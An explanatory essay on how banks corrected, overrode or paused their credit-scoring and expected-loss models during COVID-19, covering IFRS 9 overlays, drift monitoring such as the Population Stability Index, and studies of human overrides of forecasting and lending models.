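# Overriding and pausing models in a crisis: bank overlays during COVID-19 and human oversight of AI

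## What credit models produce and how people can overrule them

Banks use statistical models for two lending tasks. One model scores each loan application, and the bank uses the score to accept the application, refuse it or set the loan's price. Another estimates how much the bank will lose on its existing loans, so that it can set money aside in advance. Both are built from records of past borrowers and work only as long as new borrowers behave much as the old ones did. That was no longer a safe assumption in the spring of 2020, when governments closed large parts of the economy to slow COVID-19, and bank staff corrected, overruled or bypassed their models. Much of what they did is on record because the banks had to justify it to auditors and supervisors. People who run AI systems face a similar decision when conditions change and they still depend on the system.

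### Models that decide on loan applications

A scorecard, the commonest model for loan applications, adds up points. There is a step-by-step account in the FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling*, a chapter dated March 2007 in the manual that examiners at the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation use for credit card lenders. The modeller starts with a sample of past customers, normally at least 1,000 who paid and 1,000 who did not, plus about 750 applicants whom the bank turned away. How those 750 would have behaved is a guess, but the modeller has to make it, because a sample of accepted borrowers alone would be biased. Statistical analysis then narrows what may be hundreds of characteristics to a handful that separate good accounts from bad ones, such as current debt, past repayment and time with the present employer. Each answer earns points, and the points add up to a score. (Time with the present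 employer is worth noticing. In a lockdown, ten years' service at a restaurant is a poor guide to next month's wages.)

The bank lends to applicants at or above a cut-off score and refuses those below it. In *Credit Card Lending*, a handbook for examiners, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, describes how much lenders leave to human judgment. Some banks rely on the score alone in every case. Most large retail lenders automatically approve applicants with high scores and reject those with low ones, and send borderline cases to an underwriter, an employee who judges applications by hand. Small banks tend to treat the score as one factor among many. Scores can also determine the interest rate and the initial credit limit.

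A credit score only ranks people. An applicant with 700 points is a better risk than one with 650, but neither number is a probability of default. To get a probability, the bank calibrates the score by matching each range of scores to the default rate it has observed there. Ranking and calibration can fail separately. If defaults double at every score, the order of applicants is still right and the bank can raise its cut-off, which the FDIC calls one of the most common and often the easiest adjustments. But if a shutdown leaves waiters unable to repay while civil servants keep their incomes, the order itself is wrong, and changing the cut-off won't fix it.

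According to the OCC, scorecards predict behavior over the next six months to two years and assume that the people they score will behave much like the people in the original sample. Even in normal times, that assumption becomes less reliable as the economy, consumers' habits and the bank's own products change.

### Models that estimate losses

Banks use loss models to prepare their accounts. Under the older international rules, a bank recorded a credit loss only once there was evidence of one. Accounting standard setters changed this after the financial crisis of 2007–09. Under both the international and US rules, a bank must now provide for expected losses from the day it makes a loan, as *The new era of expected credit loss provisioning* (2017) explains. The international standard, IFRS 9, has been in force since January 2018. The amount a bank expects to lose is called the expected credit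 loss (ECL), and the amount it sets aside against that loss is called the provision.

The usual calculation multiplies three numbers:

ECL = PD × LGD × EAD

Probability of default (PD) is the chance that the borrower fails to repay. Loss given default (LGD) is the share of the debt that the bank does not recover after a default, even after selling any collateral. Exposure at default (EAD) is the amount the borrower owes when it defaults. If a bank has £1,000m of loans, a PD of 2% and an LGD of 50%, it expects £20m of the loans to default and to recover half of that. Its expected credit loss (ECL) is therefore £1,000m × 0.02 × 0.5 = £10m.

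That figure depends on how far ahead the bank looks, which under IFRS 9 depends on the loan's stage. *IFRS 9 and expected loss provisioning* (2017), a summary from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes three stages. A new loan starts in Stage 1, where the bank provides for defaults that could happen in the next 12 months. It counts the whole loss from such a default, including the part that would arrive years later. If the loan's credit risk has risen significantly since the bank made the loan, and is no longer low, the loan moves to Stage 2 and the bank must provide for defaults over its entire remaining life. This move depends on the change in the risk of default, not on the size of the expected loss. Stage 3 is for loans that are already impaired.

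Deciding that risk has risen "significantly", which moves loans from Stage 1 to Stage 2, can affect the provision more than the estimate of how much risk has risen. Suppose the £1,000m of loans have five years to run and the chance of default rises from 2% to 4% in each year. If the loans stay in Stage 1, the provision doubles from £10m to £20m. If they move to Stage 2, the provision covers the chance of default at any point in the five years, which is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18.5%. The provision is then about £92m, ignoring repayments and the discounting of later losses.

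The ECL is also an average over possible futures. A bank typically writes several economic scenarios, runs the model on each, and weights the results by how likely it thinks each scenario is, so the ECL depends on human judgement even before anyone overrules it. Say the central scenario gives the £10m above and has a weight of 60%. A downturn with a PD of 5% gives £25m and has a weight of 30%, and a boom with a PD of 1% gives £5m and has a weight of 10%. The weighted ECL is £14m. Moving ten percentage points of weight from the central scenario to the downturn adds £1.5m, even with no new information about any borrower.

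IFRS 9 also does not require a bank to use a model. In *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024), the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, notes that the standard calls for all "reasonable and supportable information", including forecasts, and does not limit the bank to risks with enough historical data to model. On that reading, a bank can correct its model's output and still comply with the standard, but it may be in breach if it leaves out a known risk because the model cannot capture it.

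US banks follow a different standard, CECL (current expected credit losses). It requires them to provide for losses over the whole contractual term of every loan from the start, and it allows them to use a single economic scenario. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Policy Statement on Allowances for Credit Losses* tells managers to consider "qualitative factor adjustments", up or down, for anything the estimate has missed, such as a natural disaster or a change in the bank's own lending standards. Managers may not adjust for information that the estimate already includes.

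### Why the size of a provision matters

When a bank raises its provision, it charges the increase against that year's profit. A bank that earns £60m before provisions and raises its provision by £20m reports a pre-tax profit of £40m. Lower profit means less capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors do. Supervisors set a minimum level of capital, so a bank that raises its provision has less room to lend and pay dividends.

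During the pandemic, EU law temporarily let banks add part of their new provisions back to capital, so those provisions did not have to reduce capital by their full amount. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2021) found that only a limited number of banks had used this relief by December 2020, and put the benefit at 1.19 percentage points of the core capital ratio.

A bank pays out no cash when it makes a provision. If the losses never come, the bank releases the provision and a later year's profit goes up. Anyone who controls the size of a provision can therefore shift profit from one year to another, and may be tempted to make large provisions in good years and small ones in bad years.

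There is some evidence that banks manage their earnings through human adjustments to model provisions. Using figures from 51 banks for the end of 2023, the ECB found that banks with higher profits before provisions had made larger adjustments on top of their models, while the provisions that came straight from the models were unrelated to profits. The ECB took this as a sign of earnings management, but a correlation across banks at one date cannot prove it. Riskier lending brings higher margins as well as higher losses, which might explain part of the pattern, though in that case the models' own provisions should also be higher at more profitable banks.

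### Five ways to overrule a model

People can intervene before a credit model runs, after it runs, or in a single case, or they can limit or stop its use. Supervisors do not all use the same terms for these interventions.

The ECB defines an **in-model adjustment** as a change to the model's inputs, parameters or calibration, made before or during its run. Staff might replace the unemployment forecast that feeds the model, or raise a PD by hand. The ECB defines an **overlay** as an adjustment "performed only after the model is operated", in which people add an amount to the output or subtract one from it. On the £1,000m of loans, staff could raise the PD from 2% to 3%, or leave the PD alone and add £5m at the end. Either way the provision is £15m. But the higher PD can also push loans into Stage 2, whereas adding £5m to the total leaves every loan in its current stage. The ECB objects to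 overlays on the total because the bank has treated a risk as serious enough to provide for, then ignored it when sorting its loans into stages.

IFRS 9 does not define an overlay, and the term is used loosely. The EBA uses it for changes to risk parameters and to the final ECL. The UK supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), uses a wider term, post-model adjustment (PMA). Saporta (2021), in *Thematic feedback from the 2020/2021 round of written auditor reporting*, a letter from the PRA to banks' finance chiefs, used it for both in-model adjustments and overlays, despite the name. A UK figure for PMAs from that year therefore covers more than an ECB figure for overlays, and comparing them directly would be misleading. The PRA has since changed the definition in *Model risk management principles for banks*, where a PMA is any adjustment to a model's output, including an override.

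An **override** decides whether a particular applicant gets a loan, whereas an overlay does not directly affect any borrower. The OCC counts any credit decision that goes against the score as an override. Refusing an applicant who passed the cut-off is a high-side override, and accepting one who failed is a low-side override. Underwriters may know something the scorecard leaves out, and the OCC treats frequent overrides as a hint that the model lacks important information. It also warns that they can be a sign of illegal discrimination, and that loans approved below the cut-off often perform worse than loans above it.

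A **restriction** keeps the model in service but limits what the bank may use it for. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to consider one when validation (a review by people independent of the model's builders) finds serious deficiencies, or when tests show that the model has breached its performance limits or probably will. The bank may then allow the model only under strict controls, or forbid its use for certain purposes. For example, a lender could keep using a scorecard to decide applications from salaried employees but stop using it for self-employed applicants. In the US, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions limits on use in a different situation, where a bank urgently needs a model before its validation is complete. That guidance covers conventional models and simpler forms of AI, but not generative AI or AI agents.

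A **pause** takes the model out of use temporarily and replaces it with a fallback, which may be a person, a fixed rule or a simpler model. A lender that already sends borderline applications to underwriters can use them as the fallback if it employs enough of them to handle the other applications too. Pausing a loss model is harder because the bank must publish a provision at every reporting date and needs another way to calculate it. The PRA includes alternative models among the controls a bank can use when a model's errors exceed its limits.

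### What happened in 2020

From March 2020, governments in Europe, North America and elsewhere ordered people to stay at home and closed shops, restaurants and hotels, many of which suddenly lost nearly all their income. To help borrowers, lenders granted payment holidays, which let customers skip instalments for some months without falling into arrears. States paid the wages of employees who had no work to do; in Britain the government covered 80% of pay, up to £2,500 a month. States also guaranteed bank loans to businesses, so that the taxpayer would bear most or all of the loss if the firm failed. Britain guaranteed 100% of its "bounce back" loans, which were for up to £50,000. Output collapsed while arrears stayed low. This combination distorted the credit data and, as Saporta wrote, nobody had calibrated the models for it. On average, UK banks' adjustments lowered the modelled losses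 in June 2020 and raised them a year later.

The International Accounting Standards Board did not change its rules, but it told companies to stop applying their existing ECL methods mechanically. Its two-page statement of 27 March, *IFRS 9 and covid-19* (2020), warned that the assumptions behind those methods might no longer hold. For example, a bank that gave a payment holiday to every borrower of a certain type should not automatically conclude that the credit risk of all those loans had risen significantly, which would have moved them all into Stage 2. The Board wanted banks to take account of both the pandemic and the government support, and accepted that this would be difficult. Where the models could not reflect these effects, banks would have to consider overlays. The Board did not say how large the overlays should be or when banks should remove them.

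## Recognising that a model no longer fits the conditions

The accounting board's warning of March 2020 left each bank to identify which of its models had stopped working. This was difficult because the loss models went wrong twice in about a year, predicting implausibly high losses in 2020 and losses that were too low in 2021.

### Losses too high, then too low

A loss model usually contains an equation that links the default rate to the state of the economy. In an invented example, a bank has data from years in which GDP growth ranged from −4% to +4%. It finds that the probability of default (PD) was 2% when the economy grew by 2%, and doubled for every three percentage points of growth lost. The equation works well within that range, giving a PD of 4% at growth of −1% and 8% at −4%, the worst year on record.

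Then the bank's economists forecast a fall of 10%. No year in the data shows how borrowers fare in such a slump, but the equation keeps doubling the PD, to 16% at −7% and 32% at −10%. On the £1,000m of loans with an LGD of 50%, the expected loss rises from £10m to £160m, even before the higher PD moves any loans into Stage 2.

In the central scenario of its *Q2 2020 Group Interim Report* (2020), HSBC forecast that the UK economy would shrink by 7.8% in 2020. In the worst scenarios, French output fell by 22% year on year in one quarter, and US unemployment reached 18.2%. HSBC wrote that these figures lay outside the historical observations on which it had built its models, and that some of the models' results looked "overly conservative" compared with other economic and credit measures.

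The models also left out government support. An equation fitted on past recessions describes people who lost their wages when they lost their work, and has no term for a government paying those wages instead. Even a 4% fall in GDP, which is within the invented bank's data, would probably have caused fewer defaults in 2020 than the equation implies. HSBC gave this as a second reason for distrusting its models, since nobody had modelled the support programmes and payment holidays before. Extrapolation and missing support terms need different remedies, because capping the GDP figure a bank feeds in limits the extrapolation but does not account for the support.

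By 2021 the forecasts were for growth again. At growth of 5%, the invented equation gives a PD of 1%, half the normal rate, and an expected loss of £5m. But an economy that shrinks by 10% and then grows by 5% is still 5.5% smaller than when it started. Because the equation is fitted on growth rates, it gives the same PD for that economy as for one growing by 5% in a boom.

Borrowers' records looked excellent too. Loss models draw on arrears and on how much of their credit limits customers have used, and Saporta found that state support had lowered both. A restaurant that survived on a guaranteed loan and a payment holiday had the record of a safe borrower. The largest adjustments at UK banks in June 2021 therefore limited how much the better outlook reduced modelled losses.

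Banks could not tell from low arrears alone how much of the improvement came from borrowers' own finances rather than government support. NatWest Group (2021) released £0.6bn of provisions in the second quarter because defaults were low and the outlook had improved, but promised to stay conservative while the government schemes wound down. HSBC (2021) thought it might release more provisions than it added over the whole year, but still kept about $2.4bn of the extra provisions it had made in 2020.

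### A change in the inputs and a change in the link

Statisticians describe these failures with two probabilities. Let X be the model's inputs about a borrower and the economy, and Y be whether the borrower defaults. P(X) describes how common each combination of inputs is. P(Y|X) is the probability of default given those inputs, which the model is meant to estimate.

If only P(X) changes, the bank has a different mix of customers or a different economy, but customers of any given kind default as often as before. Researchers call this covariate shift, virtual drift or data drift. If P(Y|X) changes, the same inputs lead to a different outcome. Researchers call this concept shift or real drift, and economists call it regime change. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) follows a standard scheme that adds a third category, prior-probability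 shift, which is a change in the overall share of defaults. In 2020 P(X) and P(Y|X) changed together, which *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) lists as mixture drift.

Suppose a lender sorts applicants into three score bands, with default rates of 1%, 3% and 8%. Half the applicants are in the best band, 30% in the middle one and 20% in the worst, so the average default rate is 3%. If the mix worsens to 30%, 30% and 40%, the average rises to 4.4%, and the scorecard predicts this correctly because borrowers in each band still default at the old rate. In a different crisis, the mix stays at 50%, 30% and 20%, but the default rate in every band triples. The true average is then 9%, while the scorecard still predicts 3%.

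A change in the inputs is harmless here only because the lender has plenty of experience with all three bands. The 10% fall in GDP was also a change in an input, but it meant applying the equation in a range where the bank had never observed the link.

### The Population Stability Index

To check whether their customers have changed, lenders compare the present mix with the mix in the data on which they built the model. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes the Population Stability Index (PSI) as the most widely used measure. For each group, the lender takes the actual share minus the expected share and multiplies it by the natural logarithm of actual over expected. The PSI is the sum:

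PSI = Σ (actual − expected) × ln(actual / expected)

For the worsening mix of applicants it comes to about 0.24.

| Score band | Expected share | Actual share | Actual − expected | ln(actual / expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.693 | 0.139 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.241 |

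By a common rule of thumb, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. Under this rule, a change can count as small even when the share of applicants in the worst band has doubled.

The thresholds have little statistical basis. According to the same review, the right cut-off depends on the size of the sample and the number of groups, and the index becomes infinite if a group is empty in one of the two samples. A lender that started recording "on furlough" as an employment status in April 2020 would have had this problem immediately. A very small group can also dominate the total. For example, one that grows from 1% of applicants to 8% adds 0.15 to the index.

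Chance also affects the PSI. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) tested the index on artificial data with a built-in shift of about 0.25, and it fell below the 0.25 cut-off in 27.5% of the data sets. Some results were bound to fall below the cut-off because the shift was almost exactly that size, so the figure does not show how often the PSI misses larger shifts. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) provides a standard error for the index, which a lender can use to test whether a change is larger than sampling noise would produce.

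The PSI's main weakness is that its formula does not include defaults, and a better threshold does not fix that. When the default rate tripled in every band, the mix of applicants stayed the same, so the PSI was zero even though the scorecard underestimated defaults by a factor of three. When the mix worsened, the PSI was 0.24 even though the scorecard was still accurate. The PSI also does not distinguish improvement from deterioration, and is again 0.24 if the mix improves from 30/30/40 to 50/30/20. A lender whose customers' scores rose in 2021 because of payment holidays and smaller card balances could have seen the PSI pass its alarm threshold and concluded that its customers had become safer.

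No monitor that uses only inputs can detect a change that affects only the link between inputs and defaults. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives a short proof. Any such monitor computes some function of the inputs, X, so if the distribution of X stays the same, the distribution of that function does too, whatever has happened to the defaults. When the researchers changed only this link in their test data, none of their input-based measures changed at all.

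A model's inputs and their link to outcomes often change together, so lenders use tests of the inputs as a proxy for changes in the link. But *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024) points out that either can change without the other, and that a large change in one may accompany a small change in the other.

Input tests can also raise an alarm for trivial reasons. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compared supply-chain data from before and during the pandemic using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The statistic was 1 for three of the six inputs in one set of tasks and for six of the seven in another. Much of this came from new identifiers for products and trading partners, which always count as a change in the data but do not necessarily make forecasts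 worse.

When an alarm is justified, the bank still has to find the cause. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that the same observed shift can come from a change in the population, which may call for retraining or recalibration, or from a fault in the data, which calls for a repair. For example, a fall in recorded arrears in mid-2020 could have meant that customers were paying on time, or that the bank's systems were recording payment holidays as on-time payments.

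### Why back-tests arrive late

A back-test compares past predictions with what then happened, so unlike the PSI it can detect a change in the relationship between a model's inputs and defaults. But the bank has to wait for the outcomes, so it cannot fully check a 12-month PD estimated in March 2020 until March 2021.

Payment holidays lengthened the time before a borrower's trouble showed up as a default. HSBC treats a loan as in default once a payment is 90 days late, or sooner if other evidence shows the borrower is in trouble, and it takes payment holidays into account when counting the days. Without a holiday, a borrower who loses her job in April 2020 misses her instalment on 1 May and is in default by the end of July. With a six-month holiday from April, her record shows nothing wrong until she misses an instalment on 1 October, and she is in default at the end of December.

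When the results did arrive, they reflected the support as well as the borrowers' own ability to repay. A bank that back-tested its spring 2020 predictions a year later would have found far fewer defaults than its model expected. The obvious correction would have been to lower the PDs, but the support was about to end, and defaults could then have risen.

Saporta recommended testing the ECL with and without manual adjustments, so that a good adjustment would not hide a bad model. Back-testing improved slowly. In November 2023 the European Banking Authority still wanted banks to invest in it, apply it to more of their models and make more use of the results.

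### What the banks noticed

In August 2020 the Bank of England asked banks and insurers how the pandemic had affected their machine-learning models. *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) covers the replies from 17 UK banks and nine foreign banks operating in the UK, which together held about 88% of UK bank assets. The Bank left out the six insurers that replied because they were too few to represent their industry. About 35% of the banks, or roughly nine, reported that their models were performing worse.

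Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, thought machine learning models probably fit less well because of large movements in the economy, such as rising unemployment and widespread relief for mortgage borrowers, which also meant banks had to recalibrate traditional models.

The survey is weak evidence about credit models. Banks reported whether the effect was small or large but gave no error rates, and they also used machine learning to handle customer enquiries and detect money laundering. A bank with one faulty minor model could give the same answer as a bank whose main lending model had failed. The survey also dates from August 2020, when many borrowers were still on payment holidays, so some banks that reported no decline may not have seen it yet.

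According to Saporta's letter of September 2021 on loss models, monitoring had picked up some deterioration in 2020, but not its full scale. The delay in back-tests was one reason. Banks had also measured performance mostly in good years and had not tested every important model, and some postponed key checks so staff could work on adjustments. Managers increasingly had to judge for themselves whether a model's output was plausible.

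The supervisor saw only one bank that had analysed which of its models were most likely to have passed their "breaking point". The bank compared the economic scenarios in its current ECL calculation with the range of scenarios it had used to calibrate each model, and compared each model's output with historical loss rates.

The invented equation fails both comparisons. A GDP forecast of −10% is far outside the range of −4% to +4%, and a PD of 32% is not credible without further explanation if the worst default rate on record is 9%. The second comparison can catch problems that the first misses, because a model can produce an absurd figure from ordinary inputs. It would also have been useful in 2021, when the suspicious PDs were unusually low. Neither comparison requires new defaults, so a bank could have made both in the first weeks of the crisis. The letter doesn't name the bank or report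 how well the bank's analysis identified the failing models.

HSBC described a similar exercise in its 2020 interim report. It identified groups of loans whose results looked too high against historical benchmarks, then set the worst economic inputs at which it still considered each model reliable. For its probability-of-default models covering banks and governments, the limit was GDP growth five standard deviations below the long-term average. HSBC reran the models with inputs capped at such limits, and its credit experts used the results as a starting point for their own adjustments.

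Five standard deviations is a generous limit. If growth averages 2% with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the limit is −8%. HSBC's central forecast for the UK in 2020 would just fit inside it, but historical data would contain almost no evidence of how the model performs at that level. The limit prevents the most extreme results, but results just inside it may still be inaccurate.

### Setting an operating boundary in advance

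HSBC set its limits during the crisis, but the Prudential Regulation Authority now expects banks to set them while developing a model. The regulator defines the operating boundary as the range of the sample data used to estimate the model, including how the inputs varied together. Developers then test the model on plausible scenarios and vary its inputs to find where its performance becomes unacceptable.

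For the invented equation, the developer first writes down the observed range of GDP growth, −4% to +4%, then lowers growth in small steps and watches the PD. The PD passes 9%, the worst default rate on record, at growth of about −4.5%. The developer might therefore set the lower boundary at −4%, where the data end, and treat anything below −4.5% as unusable without a correction. The upper boundary needs the same care. Growth of 5% in 2021 would have breached it, so the bank would have had warning of both failures.

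A check on a model's inputs has to cover their combination as well as each input separately. The data used to build the model may include years with a deep fall in output and years with low unemployment, but no year with both. Both occurred in 2020, because state-paid wages kept people in their jobs while output collapsed. The PRA's definition therefore covers how the inputs moved together.

A bank can also set limits for conditions that are not inputs to its model. The share of borrowers on payment holidays was close to zero before 2020. An alert set at, say, 2% would have triggered a review within weeks and stayed active in 2021 for as long as the holidays lasted. Saporta asked for early-warning measures of this general kind but did not prescribe any.

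The PRA expects banks to record each model's boundaries in their model inventory, and directors to understand the boundaries of the most important models. According to the PRA, a bank should assume a higher risk of error when a model is used outside its boundaries, although the model may still be right. A model may also be wrong within its boundaries because the relationship it relies on has changed.

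A boundary also applies only to the model on which the developers tested it. In *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) object that financial controls assume a model stays the same between reviews, whereas some AI systems retrain continually. They propose tracking the covariance between the costs a system faces and the decisions it takes, and comparing it with its level at the last validation. So far they have demonstrated this monitor only on synthetic data.

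### Detecting a shift before outcomes are known

Recent research has tried to shorten the wait for outcomes. One method is to look for a general rise in the uncertainty scores attached to a model's predictions, which might show that conditions have changed. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves that, for models that rank company shares, this method cannot work when only the link between inputs and outcomes has changed. The scores are computed from the inputs, so if the inputs look the same, the scores do too, and no way of combining them does better than chance.

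*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents another approach, D3M, which monitors several models for growing disagreement instead of measuring the shift itself. Suppose two equations fit the years with growth between −4% and +4% equally well, but below −4% the PD keeps doubling in one and levels off in the other. At −10% the first gives a PD of 32% and the second perhaps 10%. The gap shows that the bank's data cannot establish which is right. If the mix of customers changes in a way both equations handle well, they still agree and D3M raises no false alarm, which is its advantage over the PSI. The paper proves that D3M detects harmful shifts under certain assumptions about how the data change. These assumptions matter because, if state support changes the link between growth and defaults but not the inputs, the two equations agree as closely as before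 even though both are wrong.

To detect that kind of change, a bank needs at least some outcomes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) shows how to do it with only a few. The method uses the model's predictions in place of the missing outcomes, then corrects them with a small sample of real ones. Suppose a model predicts an average default rate of 3% for 10,000 borrowers, and the bank knows the outcomes for 300 of them. The model predicted 3% for those 300 too, but 6% defaulted. Adding the difference to the original prediction gives an estimate of 6% for the whole group. With only 300 known outcomes, that estimate could be off by nearly three percentage points either way, but even the low end would be above 3%, so the bank would know that the model was underestimating defaults.

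This suits systems whose output people can check straight away. In one of the researchers' case studies, a second language model judges the one being monitored. Defaults are harder because they take a long time to emerge for every borrower, and a bank can't pay to learn 300 outcomes early. The research on share rankings suggests that using whatever part of the outcome is already known could partly solve this. A lender could use first missed instalments or requests for payment holidays. It could also telephone a random sample of borrowers and ask whether they still have an income.

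Claims that a detector works deserve some suspicion. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) argues that an alarm depends on which two periods someone chooses to compare, and that it is often infeasible to check whether a real change took place. A bank that compared April 2021 with April 2020 might find little change, since both months were abnormal. Researchers often judge detectors by whether the model's accuracy improves when an alarm triggers retraining. But a detector that goes off often makes the model retrain often on recent data, which can raise accuracy even if the alarms are wrong.

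Some evidence that a model no longer fits comes from outside the data. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* describes how practitioners draw on domain experts when they have no outcomes to check the model against. In March 2020, a loan officer who heard about the wage scheme could tell that same day that the old relation between economic output and defaults no longer held, though not how much it had changed.

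## Judging whether people know something the model does not

The loan officer who heard about the wage scheme in March 2020 had good reason to think that the bank's loss model was wrong. But a bank that rejects a PD of 32% has to replace it, and the people who chose the new figure had never seen a lockdown either, so their figure could easily be worse.

### The broken-leg argument

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard argument for overruling a formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he broke his leg this morning. We would abandon the 90% estimate. The equation may be excellent, but it has no term for broken legs because hardly anyone in the sample had one. The injury is easy to verify, and we don't need data to know that it will probably keep him at home.

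Meehl's 1954 book compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas, and the formulas nearly always did at least as well, so he was not defending human judgement in general. In a 1996 preface, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl cited a later count of 136 studies, of which no more than 5% favoured the clinician.

Some psychologists objected that group statistics don't apply to individuals. Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent does not have an 80% chance of reoffending. Allport thought the delinquent would either reoffend or not, and that someone who knew all the causes could predict which. Meehl agreed that every case is unique. But nobody knows all the causes, and someone who departs from the statistic on a hunch will usually be wrong more often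 than someone who sticks to it.

But people often think they have found a broken leg when they haven't. In a 1989 review in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who were free to overrule a formula found too many exceptions, so their wrong changes outnumbered their right ones. This can happen even to someone who is good at spotting real exceptions. Suppose 10 of 1,000 loan applicants have the equivalent of a broken leg, such as a redundancy notice that arrived yesterday. An underwriter spots nine of them, but she also wrongly sees an exception in 5% of the other 990, or about 50 people. She overrides the scorecard about 59 times and has a decisive fact in only nine of those cases.

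### Managers who change sales forecasts

Companies that forecast sales override a model's forecasts thousands of times a year and soon learn the outcome. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with actual sales. Software produced a forecast for each product, and managers changed it if they thought they knew better, for instance because a promotion was coming. In three of the companies, the changes improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to help, but small ones often made forecasts worse, and upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones.

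A working paper from the same project, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives separate figures for the three manufacturers. Errors are percentages of actual sales.

| Direction of change | Forecasts changed | Average error before | Average error after | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Downward | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |

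After upward changes, the median error fell slightly but the average rose by more than ten points, so a minority of very bad changes was responsible for the increase. For upward and downward changes together, the average error fell from about 37% to 34%. It would have fallen to 28% if the managers had made only their downward changes.

People often adjusted the software's forecasts in the wrong direction. When they made smaller upward changes, sales beat the software's forecast only 55% of the time, little better than chance, compared with 74% for larger ones. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, suggest that people make large changes only when they have solid information, because senior managers will notice if a large change goes wrong. People often make small changes to show that they are doing their job. They can also find a reason for any movement in a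 sales graph, even a random one. For example, they might explain a rise in sales by saying that customers stocked up before a price increase, and then blame interest rates when customers didn't stock up before last year's increase.

Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism for the bad upward changes to sales forecasts, since sales and marketing staff are enthusiastic about their own promotions. Optimism about loan losses would lower the estimates instead, so this evidence suggests that banks' downward adjustments deserve more suspicion than upward ones. UK banks' adjustments lowered modelled losses on average in June 2020, but the banks had a concrete reason to make them, since their models left out government support.

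At the fourth company, a retailer, upward changes by staff doubled the average error, from 32% to 65%. The staff were working out how much stock to hold so that the shops would rarely run out, and calling the result a forecast, instead of estimating likely sales. Bank staff make the same mistake if they add a safety margin to a figure that should be an expected loss.

People do not necessarily learn from the results of their overrides. Fildes and Goodwin (2021), in *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems*, followed a pharmaceutical company for fifteen years. Its managers believed they used their forecasting software extensively, but they overrode most of its forecasts, often making them less accurate.

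### Lenders who depart from an AI model

Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), in *Machine plus man*, ran a randomised experiment with 428 lenders, all suppliers that let business customers pay later. A neural network gave the lenders a score and a recommended credit limit for each customer. At the end of November 2018, the researchers gave about half of the lenders an on-screen slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit, and invited them to use it if they had private information. None of the lenders knew about the experiment.

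A draft of *Machine + Man* (2019) reports that late payment fell 13% more among lenders with the slider than among those without. The gain came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model had little data. The slider made no measurable difference for listed companies or for private ones that used social media. Customers with many competing suppliers paid worse when lenders had the slider. The lenders may have been willing to accept that because orders grew much faster for those with the slider, so an override that predicts credit risk poorly can still be good for business.

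The researchers had only two months of outcome data, and they did not preregister which customer groups they would compare. The lenders without the slider could also depart from the recommended limit to some extent, so the experiment compared lenders with more and less discretion and did not test the model on its own.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (2025). An AI model using more than 20,000 variables recommends whether to approve each loan and on what terms. A loan officer then interviews the applicant for about half an hour and makes the final decision. For loans approved in 2024, the researchers compared the actual profit with what the model's terms would have earned. The officers did better than the model in 52% of cases, but on average their changes reduced profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent.

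The officers' contribution varied widely around that average. They added more when their notes contained information such as a relative's willingness to help the borrower or the story behind a lawsuit. They did worse with borrowers they knew personally, late on Fridays when they had weekly targets to meet, and in the half-hour before dinner. In July 2024 the company began explicitly considering the default rate of past loans when it assessed its officers. After that, the damage from personal ties and targets mostly shrank, but complicated cases and tiredness did more harm than before.

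Chen and colleagues could study only approved loans, so they may have missed some of the officers' best decisions. If an officer turned down an applicant whom the model would have approved, nobody knows whether the applicant would have repaid. However, the model had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that the officers approved, so the officers often overrode it.

People deciding without a model do worse still, at least in car lending. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complex ones. This raises doubts about automating the easy applications and sending the borderline ones to an underwriter, as many lenders do.

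Hiring shows a similar pattern. In 2018 Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li published a study of 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers could ignore the result, and those who did so more often, when choosing from similar applicants, hired people who left sooner. If the managers had mostly been acting on good private information, the people they hired against the test's advice should have stayed longer. But the researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed, and a manager may care about other things too.

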